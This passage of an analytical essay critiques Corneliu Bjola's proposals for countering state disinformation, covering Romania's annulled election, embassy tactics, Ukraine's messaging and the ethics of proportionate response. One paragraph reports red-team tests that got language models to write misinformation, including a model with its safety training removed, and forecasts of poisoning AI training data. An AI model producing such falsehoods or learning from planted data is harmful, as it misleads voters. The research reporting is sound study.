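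Critics objected to the evidence and the timing. The same court had validated the first round four days earlier. Elena Lasconi, who had come second and would have faced Georgescu in the runoff, condemned the decision. In January 2025 the Venice Commission, which advises the Council of Europe on constitutional law, warned that courts should not annul elections on classified intelligence alone, because outsiders cannot check it. It also noted that it is hard to prove that an online campaign changed a result.

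Bjola's claim is compatible with the court's reasoning, since a lawful decision can still please an adversary. But he could have said the same of any outcome. Russia would also have succeeded if Georgescu had become president, or if he had narrowly lost and it had then emerged that the authorities had ignored the intelligence. Bjola doesn't say what the court should have done instead, and his only evidence of what Moscow wanted beforehand is the general pattern of Russian conduct.

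The rerun in May 2025 offers some evidence on whether confidence collapsed. The authorities barred Georgescu from standing, and his ally George Simion took about 41% in the first round. In November, Simion had won about 14%, and he and Georgescu some 37% between them, so his share in May may not reflect much of a backlash. Nicușor Dan, the pro-European mayor of Bucharest, won the runoff with 53.6%. Turnout rose from about 53% in November to almost 65% in the runoff, which suggests that people had not given up on elections, although some may have voted in anger.

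### Four new bodies for NATO

Bjola concludes more broadly from Romania that NATO reacts too late. He proposes a four-part framework called Dynamic Information Resilience. The first two parts would break up disinformation networks over the long term, and the other two would stop an adversary from using those networks at a critical moment.

| Proposed body | Task | What Bjola thinks it could have done in Romania |
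|---|---|---|
| Information Threat Intelligence Hub | Detect and attribute manipulation, with the help of AI | Tracked disinformation on TikTok and warned before it escalated |
| Global Counter-Hybrid Alliance | Coordinate NATO, the EU and partners such as Japan and Australia, including on sanctions | Put diplomatic pressure on platforms and exposed collusion between Russian and Chinese actors |
| Hybrid Threat Escalation Framework | Set thresholds for NATO to act without invoking Article 5, its collective defence clause | Sent forensic experts or started joint cybersecurity operations |
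| Resilient Narratives Task Force | Answer disinformation in real time, with officials, journalists and influencers | Posted verified messages on TikTok |

Bjola supports none of these counterfactuals with an example of a similar body succeeding. The hub would have had only a few weeks to find the accounts, and NATO has no power to demand the platform's data. The Commission has that power, yet it had not finished its case after nearly two years. Spotting suspicious accounts is quicker than building a legal case, though, so the hub could conceivably have given a useful warning.

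The proposed alliance could only have exposed collusion if there was any. Bjola's evidence for it is damage to cables in the Baltic Sea and Chinese hacking of Ukrainian websites before the war, neither of which involves TikTok. An algorithm manipulated by fake engagement would promote Georgescu just as readily as one whose owners wanted him to win.

The task force might have done harm. Georgescu's story was that a corrupt elite served foreign interests, and a foreign military alliance posting against him on TikTok in the last week of the campaign would have seemed to confirm it. Governments should avoid that reaction, according to Bjola's own theory of reflexive control. None of the four bodies would have dealt with Peșchir's gifts either. Romania needed an electoral authority for that, one that asked how a candidate with no declared spending was so visible on TikTok.

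### What generative AI has added so far

The Romanian case therefore provides little evidence about generative AI, but other sources show that influence operations certainly use it. The Norwegian defence research institute FFI reviewed cases of election interference in *Valgpåvirkning i 2023 og 2024* and found extensive use of AI tools, above all to produce credible content. DFRLab's *The evolving role of AI-generated media in shaping disinformation campaigns* (2025) examines a more modest use, profile pictures. A generated face makes a fake account look like a real person's and, unlike a stolen photo, has no original for an investigator to find.

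Influence operations that use AI do not always succeed. In *Cheap Tricks*, Graphika, a company that tracks such operations, studied nine of them, including Russian and Chinese ones. All nine used generative AI, but most of what they made with it was poor and attracted little engagement from real users. In a 2025 study in *PNAS Nexus*, however, Morgan Wack and colleagues found that one Russian-linked site published more articles, on a wider range of subjects, after it began using a language model to rewrite other outlets' news. Readers in a survey experiment found the new articles about as persuasive as the old ones.

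AI appears more effective in experiments on persuasion. Kobi Hackenburg of the UK's AI Security Institute and colleagues reported in *Science* in December 2025 on three experiments in which 76,977 people discussed political issues with one of 19 language models. Models became up to 51% more persuasive when trained specifically to persuade, and up to 27% more persuasive when instructed well. Tailoring the argument to the individual added much less. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. In a companion study in *Nature*, Hause Lin and colleagues had about 2,300 Americans talk to a chatbot that favoured one candidate in the 2024 election. The chatbot that argued for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. In similar experiments in Canada and Poland, opposition voters moved by about ten points.

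These effects are much larger than any that Eady and colleagues could detect from Russian posts on Twitter. But the participants had agreed to hold a conversation, unlike users scrolling past a stranger's post. The results on tailoring also weaken the common fear of personalised persuasion. *Online Influence Campaigns* (2025) describes how easily an operator can now identify susceptible users from their digital footprint, and Bjola made a similar point about reflexive control. Identifying them may still help an operator decide whom to approach, even if a personalised argument works hardly better than a good general one.

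Two publications from the NATO StratCom COE go further. In *Beyond Spam Bots*, Bergmanis-Korāts and Chia (2026) tried to make eight language models produce misinformation and other forbidden output. Their success rate for misinformation ranged from 5.75% with the most resistant commercial model to 80% with an open model whose safety training had been removed. They conclude that software could already run a whole campaign with little supervision. But their test measured whether a model will write falsehoods, and operators could already produce plenty of those. In *The NextGen Information Environment*, Bolt and Lange-Ionatamishvili (2026) collect experts' forecasts, including one that adversaries will increasingly plant false data for AI models to learn from. Operators would then not have to start a conversation, because people already ask these models questions. Bolt and Lange-Ionatamishvili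 disclaim any certainty about the forecasts.

The evidence so far supports Bjola's concern about cheap production more than any fear that AI is already swinging elections. Most of it comes from models from 2025 or earlier. Stronger models have since replaced them, so the evidence probably understates what an operator could do now. The Romanian case also suggests that AI might matter most in hiding coordination. One sign of coordination there was that accounts on several platforms posted nearly identical messages. A language model can word every message differently at almost no cost, so investigators of the next such campaign may not have that clue.

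## How states should answer, and within what moral limits

Bjola's proposals for NATO would take years and a large budget. He wrote the 2019 Elcano paper for embassies that need a smaller-scale response to false stories about themselves. The paper's five tactics run roughly from the least to the most provocative: ignoring, debunking, turning the tables, discrediting and disrupting. Bjola treats the last two as an escalation and asks when it would be reasonable, but leaves the question open. He had come closer to an answer in his August 2018 ethics essay.

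### Five tactics for an embassy

Ignoring trolls is often the default. They want attention, so silence gives them less reason to continue, keeps the embassy's own message in view and spares its staff some abuse. Bjola gives the example of the US ambassador's team in Moscow at the time, which, unlike McFaul, stayed out of arguments with its critics. But silence leaves false statements unchallenged, trolls may take it for passivity, and the embassy may miss the chance to stop a story while it is still small. Bjola gives no rule for recognising when to step in. An embassy could wait until people outside the original circle of accounts begin to share the story, since an earlier reply would mostly advertise it.

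Debunking means correcting the falsehood with evidence, as the German foreign ministry set out to do with #EuropeUnited. Bjola recommends using well-made visuals and sources that share the audience's point of view, and offering an alternative account instead of a bare denial. Suppose people hear a rumour that an embassy closed its visa office to punish the host country. Denying the motive would leave them wondering why the office closed, but explaining that a pipe burst would give them something else to believe. Bjola expects such methods to dilute disinformation but not eliminate it.

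He also warns, citing a Slate article, that contradicting people directly may strengthen beliefs rooted in ideology. Researchers call this the backfire effect, and later work has mostly failed to find it. The best-known evidence was a 2010 paper by Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler, in which some conservatives became more convinced that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction after they read a correction. Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter then tested corrections on 52 issues with more than 10,100 people, and reported in 2019 that no correction backfired. Nyhan wrote in 2021 that the effect is rare. He thinks false beliefs last because the benefit of a correction fades while politicians and media keep repeating the false claim.

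An embassy therefore has little reason to fear that a correction will strengthen people's belief in a falsehood. It has more reason to fear that the correction will spread the falsehood to people who hadn't seen it. Such experiments don't measure this risk because their participants have usually just read the falsehood. Correcting a fact also doesn't necessarily change an attitude. When Nyhan, Porter, Reifler and Wood showed Donald Trump's supporters fact-checks of his 2016 campaign statements, the supporters' beliefs became more accurate, but they liked him as much as before.

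Turning the tables means using the opponent's own words against them, usually as a joke. In June 2018 Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, tweeted that Israel was a "malignant cancerous tumor" that had to be removed. The Israeli embassy in Washington replied with a meme from the teen comedy *Mean Girls*. The reply spread widely, and Bjola credits it with drawing attention to Israel's case for a harsher line on Iran. He admits that a joke can fail or backfire if the embassy misjudges its audience, and that too many jokes don't fit the seriousness people expect of diplomats.

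Discrediting aims to stop the audience from trusting anything a source says. After the poisoning of Sergei Skripal and his daughter in March 2018, pro-Kremlin accounts claimed variously that the nerve agent came from Sweden, that Ukraine had used it to frame Russia, that a British research facility had leaked it, and even that Skripal's mother-in-law was involved. Britain's Foreign Office argued that because Russian sources had produced more than 20 explanations, nobody should trust the next one. This approach works well against a campaign designed to confuse, whose operators lose little when one story fails but lose some credibility when the audience notices how many there are.

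Bjola considers the campaign a success, with reservations. One is that the Kremlin's credibility in the West was already low after the seizure of Crimea and the shooting down of flight MH17. Another is that discrediting an opponent tends to escalate the dispute, and does little to deter one that faces no greater consequences than before. He says the campaign helped win Britain the support of its partners. In the ethics essay, however, he attributes that support to Britain's careful statement of its case and its offer to let Russia explain. All of these may have helped, as may the intelligence Britain shared with its allies, and Bjola doesn't try to separate their effects.

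Disrupting is meant to make disinformation harder for the opponent to spread. The ministry maps the opponent's followers, traces how falsehoods travel among them and identifies the gatekeepers, the accounts that can pass content between groups or hold it back. If only two accounts connect a fringe group to a wider public, persuading their owners may be enough to contain a rumour. Bjola describes how Israel's foreign ministry does this with anti-Semitic content. It ranks gatekeepers by influence, contacts them online, tells them that hate speech is passing through their accounts, and builds a relationship with them in the hope that they will stop sharing it. In extreme cases, Bjola thinks ministries should work with platforms to isolate gatekeepers who promote hate and violence.

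Bjola does not report how many gatekeepers the Israeli ministry won over. He concedes that many embassies lack the skills for this tactic, and that a ministry could abuse it to stifle legitimate criticism. That danger is greater than with the other tactics, because a ministry can use the same map to find the people spreading a hoax and the government's most influential critics.

### Evidence from Ukraine's wartime posts

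The Elcano paper relies on a handful of posts and campaigns, most of them successful. For a later article in *International Affairs* (2025), Bjola and Alicia Fjällhed of Lund University analysed a larger set of 145 high-engagement posts on Twitter, now X, from ten Ukrainian governmental and non-governmental accounts. They chose three periods: the first weeks of the full-scale invasion in early 2022, the counter-offensive and Russia's attempted annexations that August and September, and the first anniversary of the invasion.

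Bjola and Fjällhed sorted the messages into two kinds. The "Projecting Self" builds solidarity through stories of resilience and shared values, as a photograph of a wedding in a bomb shelter would. The "Distancing Self" delegitimises Russia by pointing to its violations of international norms, as a map of shelled hospitals would. Distancing became more prominent when Russian aggression intensified, and projecting dominated in calmer phases. They conclude that a country at war should keep adjusting the balance between the two, because a poor balance makes its story incoherent. In a post about the results, Bjola (2025) recommended "credibility over spectacle".

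The evidence for this advice is thin. Every post in the sample had attracted high engagement, so the study has no unsuccessful posts for comparison, and a more spectacular or less balanced post might have done just as well. The sample also averages only about five posts per account in each period. It supports the finding that the mix of popular messages changed with the war better than the claim that adapting the mix made the messages popular.

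*The Ukrainian meme machine* (2025), by Bjola and Michaela Coplen, examines the memes that Ukrainian state-affiliated accounts direct at Western audiences, and treats this "quantum humour" as a strategic instrument of digital diplomacy. According to A'Beckett's *Appreciation of Black Humour Memes in the Context of the Russo-Ukrainian War* (2025), audiences enjoy such humour when they agree with the joker that the target deserves to lose power, but tend to reject it as offensive when they see the target as brave or vulnerable. A meme about Russian tanks that delights people in Warsaw may therefore do harm in a country where many admire Russia, and a Ukrainian embassy there would need another tactic.

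In the Reuters Institute's *From memes to morale*, Bjola emphasises a different benefit of humour, that it showed Ukrainians' bravery to the world. Giles, in *Humour in online information warfare*, found several clear benefits for the defending side but concluded that humour cannot replace monitoring, debunking and user education. Chernobrov (2025), in *Strategic narratives and participatory repertoires*, goes further and questions how much such humour affects the success of public diplomacy.

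A successful joke can also be a diplomatic risk. In September 2024 the German foreign ministry used X to answer Trump's criticism of German energy policy, and added that Germans don't eat cats and dogs either. *Der Spiegel* interviewed Bjola about why the post did so well and when ministries should joke. Eight weeks later Trump won the election, and the ministry had to work with a government whose leader it had mocked.

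### Harm and the duty to be truthful

Even a tactic that works may be wrong, and Bjola thinks a government's tactics will eventually stop working if it behaves badly. His ethics essay is based on the idea that moral authority is a source of power. Others give priority to an actor's arguments only while its conduct meets certain moral expectations. A government that lies about disinformation makes it easier for propagandists to say that everyone lies.

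According to Bjola, democracies in peacetime have usually put free expression ahead of fighting falsehood, but hybrid warfare changes this balance by blurring the line between peace and war. A targeted state may therefore respond, but to keep its moral authority it must show that disinformation has harmed it, that it has the standing to act, and that its response is proportionate. These conditions parallel just cause, legitimate authority and proportionality in just war theory, although Bjola considers the parallel limited because disinformation does a different kind of harm.

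A state needs truthfulness and prudence to show harm. Truthfulness means presenting the evidence without deliberate omission or exaggeration, and preferably publishing the raw data. Bjola assumed that platforms could easily compile and release this data, but that is less true now that X has ended free access for researchers and Meta has closed CrowdTangle, its tool for tracking public posts.

Prudence concerns attribution. When a state cannot identify the sender directly, Bjola allows it to infer a likely culprit from a pattern of earlier conduct, and suggests inviting the accused to reply. But a pattern can mislead, as it might have in Romania, where a governing party reportedly paid for one of the campaigns that helped Georgescu.

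Bjola uses Britain's response to the Skripal poisoning as his model for both attributes, but it was less exemplary than he suggests. Theresa May's government gave Moscow until the end of the next day to explain itself, which was closer to an ultimatum than an invitation. In April 2018 the Foreign Office deleted a tweet saying that scientists at the Porton Down laboratory had established that the nerve agent was produced in Russia. The laboratory's chief executive had just said that they had identified the substance but not its precise source. The mistake did not undo Britain's case, which also rested on intelligence, but the Russian embassy in London quickly pointed out the deletion. The episode supports Bjola's principle better than his own example does, because one overstatement gave Russia an accurate criticism to make.

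### Standing, and the end of the Global Engagement Center

A body's moral standing to counter disinformation depends on its accountability, integrity and effectiveness. An accountable body submits to public scrutiny, and a body with integrity acts in line with its stated aims. Bjola counts effectiveness as a moral attribute because containing disinformation protects people's ability to communicate online. He sees a trade-off between governments, which have money and expertise but arouse suspicion, and independent groups, which are more credible but poorer. His examples of independent groups are Ukraine's StopFake and the "Lithuanian Elves", some 5,000 volunteers who hunt for trolls and fake accounts.

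Accountability matters because official bodies make mistakes. The EU's East StratCom Team listed several articles in Dutch media as disinformation, then withdrew the listing in early 2018 after the outlets sued. The Dutch parliament called for the closure of the website that had published the list.

A harder case has since arisen in the United States over the State Department's Global Engagement Center, which Bjola names as one of the bodies fighting disinformation. The Center began in 2016 by countering terrorist propaganda and later also took on disinformation by foreign states. After a 14-month investigation, the House Committee on Small Business (2024) concluded that the Center had circumvented its mandate and that the federal government had funded groups that tried to cut off news outlets' revenue because of their lawful speech. One grantee, the Global Disinformation Index, also rated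 American news sites for advertisers, and in 2022 it placed the *Daily Wire* and the *Federalist* among the ten riskiest.

Congress let the Center's mandate expire in December 2024. The State Department reorganised it into a new office, which Secretary of State Marco Rubio closed in April 2025, accusing it of censorship and waste, as The Japan Times (2025) reported. Democrats replied that the closure ceded the global information space to Russia and China, according to KSL's *US State Department closing office aimed at countering foreign disinformation*. The *Daily Wire*, the *Federalist*'s publisher and the state of Texas settled their lawsuit against the department in April 2026. The department agreed not to use technology to knowingly suppress or demonetise Americans' protected speech, according to Bloomberg Law's *Daily Wire, Trump State Department Resolve Censorship Claims* (2026).

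Whether the Center had ever done so remains disputed. The Justice Department itself called the censorship "alleged" when it announced the settlement, and DiResta, in *Settlements-as-Spin*, stresses that nobody proved the claim in court. By the time of the settlement, the administration defending the case agreed with the plaintiffs. Type Investigations' *How ideas of a vast censorship network moved from the online fringe* (2026) traces the accusation to a theory that had circulated for a decade on far-right blogs and podcasts. Members of Congress called it a "baseless conspiracy theory" in a letter to Rubio published by the Senate Foreign Relations Committee (2025).

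In August 2026 Sarah Rogers, the under secretary for public diplomacy, published what she called the "GEC Files" as proof that the Center had joined in censorship around the 2020 election. DiResta (2026) argues in *The "GEC Files" Don't Show a Censorship Operation* that they do not prove this. In *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research Is Good Again*, DiResta writes that the Republican congressman Jim Jordan had released the files three years earlier. DiResta knows the subject well but has a stake in it, having helped run the research partnership that Rogers accused of the censorship.

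By Bjola's criteria, the Center did poorly on accountability even if it censored nobody. The Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University had to sue to get records of the Center's contacts with platforms. The records cover about a year in 2021 and 2022 and mostly concern Russia's war in Ukraine, according to the Knight Institute's *FOIA Lawsuit*. Center officials met Meta employees several times and flagged content that might break Facebook's rules. Meta could refuse to remove it, but a company may hesitate to refuse a government that regulates it. A public log of what the Center flagged would have let outsiders check whether any of it came from Americans.

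The Center's fate also exposes an ambiguity in Bjola's concept of moral authority, which he defines partly by how an actor behaves and partly by whether others give its arguments priority. If the accusation was false, the Center lost its authority without having done what its critics said. An agency can cultivate all the attributes Bjola lists and deserve trust, but much of the public may still not trust it.

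### How far may the response go?

The last attribute is responsibility, which means matching the response to the circumstances and leaving room for relations to improve. Bjola borrows the distinction between narrow and wide proportionality from just war theory. Narrow proportionality limits action to the direct perpetrators, while wide proportionality can extend it to decision-makers or even to people who are not liable. Action that harms people who are not liable needs a "lesser-evil" justification, which requires that it prevent a substantially greater harm.

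That calculation is difficult for disinformation because its harm often appears late. Bjola therefore considers how often attacks occur as well as the harm they do, and proposes a rough scale.

| Frequency of disinformation | Harm | Response Bjola permits |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Diffuse | Defensive measures, such as exposing patterns and teaching media literacy |
| Significant | Plausibly serious | Narrow action against direct perpetrators |
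| High | Great harm reasonably certain | Wide offensive action against perpetrators and decision-makers, even at the risk of affecting people who are not liable |

Bjola models offensive action on the joint operation by the EU, Canada and the United States against Islamic State media outlets. He thinks similar operations could be justified against state-sponsored networks that threaten elections or referendums, although they might lead to profiling communities or amplify the message.

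The scale works as long as frequency and harm rise together, but some campaigns fit none of its rows. A contractor might publish 5,000 anti-government posts a month that are seen almost entirely by the contractor's own fake accounts, so frequency is high and harm is close to nil. A single forged bank record that seems to show the leading candidate taking a bribe might be released 36 hours before a vote and seen by millions of people. Its frequency is minimal, but the harm could be severe and impossible to undo.

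If a response requires both the frequency and the harm in its row, the state may only defend itself, whether it faces the ignored posts or the forgery. That seems right for the posts. But if investigators have traced the forger's server, it is hard to see why the state should have to wait for a second forgery before disabling that server. If frequency can replace harm, the result is worse, because the contractor's useless posts would justify the strongest response. The most charitable reading is that frequency counts only as evidence of harm that has yet to appear. The forgery then causes no difficulty, because its possible harm is easy to foresee. But frequency is weak evidence of harm. Eady and colleagues found many Russian posts in 2016 but no measurable effect on opinions.

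The frequency of posts is better evidence of hostility. Bjola draws on the philosopher Peter Strawson, who held that people are justified in resenting those who show them ill will. A state that has received 5,000 hostile posts can reasonably stop giving the sender the benefit of the doubt. This supports stronger action against the sender, but not against anyone else.

Suppose the contractor's posts appear in a forum for a country's Russian-speaking minority, with 280 real members and 20 fake ones. Closing the forum would silence 280 people who have done nothing wrong. To justify this as the lesser evil, the government would have to show that the posts would otherwise do much greater harm, which it cannot do by counting them. Frequency can matter indirectly, because small harms add up and a long record makes further attacks more likely, but both arguments need some estimate of what each attack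 does. A rule that substituted frequency for harm would also be easy to exploit. Posts now cost almost nothing to produce, so an adversary could flood the forum to provoke the government into closing it, the kind of reaction that reflexive control is meant to produce.

The framework in *Toward an Ethical Framework for Countering Extremist Propaganda Online* (Henschke and Reed, 2021) handles the two invented campaigns better. It starts from a presumption in favour of free speech but allows disruption if the speech shows significant disrespect for individuals, is likely to cause significant harm, or belongs to a significant pattern of extremist behaviour. One of these grounds can be enough, so the forged record would qualify for its likely harm, even as a first offence. Repetition counts against the speaker responsible for it, so it can justify extending a ban from one item to that speaker's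 whole account or site, as when platforms banned the conspiracy theorist Alex Jones in 2018. By analogy, a platform could remove the contractor's fake accounts and leave the other 280 members alone.

Henschke and Reed also ask for transparency, respect for privacy, a legitimate decision-maker, and evidence that the measure works. They treat efficacy as part of proportionality, since a measure that restricts speech and achieves nothing does only harm. They admit that "significant" is vague even though much of their argument depends on it, and that success in preventing extremism is hard to measure. Their account of legitimacy fits a state dealing with its own citizens, or a platform with its users, better than a state dealing with a foreign government.

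Henschke and Reed's conditions would still restrain the most intrusive of Bjola's tactics. A ministry that approaches gatekeepers would have to identify itself immediately or as soon as it could, because the two hold that a government programme that works only through deception should be redesigned. If a platform isolated a gatekeeper at a ministry's request, the gatekeeper would have to be told which posts were the reason and given a quick way to appeal. Bjola asks how to prevent abuse of this tactic, but the Elcano paper includes neither safeguard.
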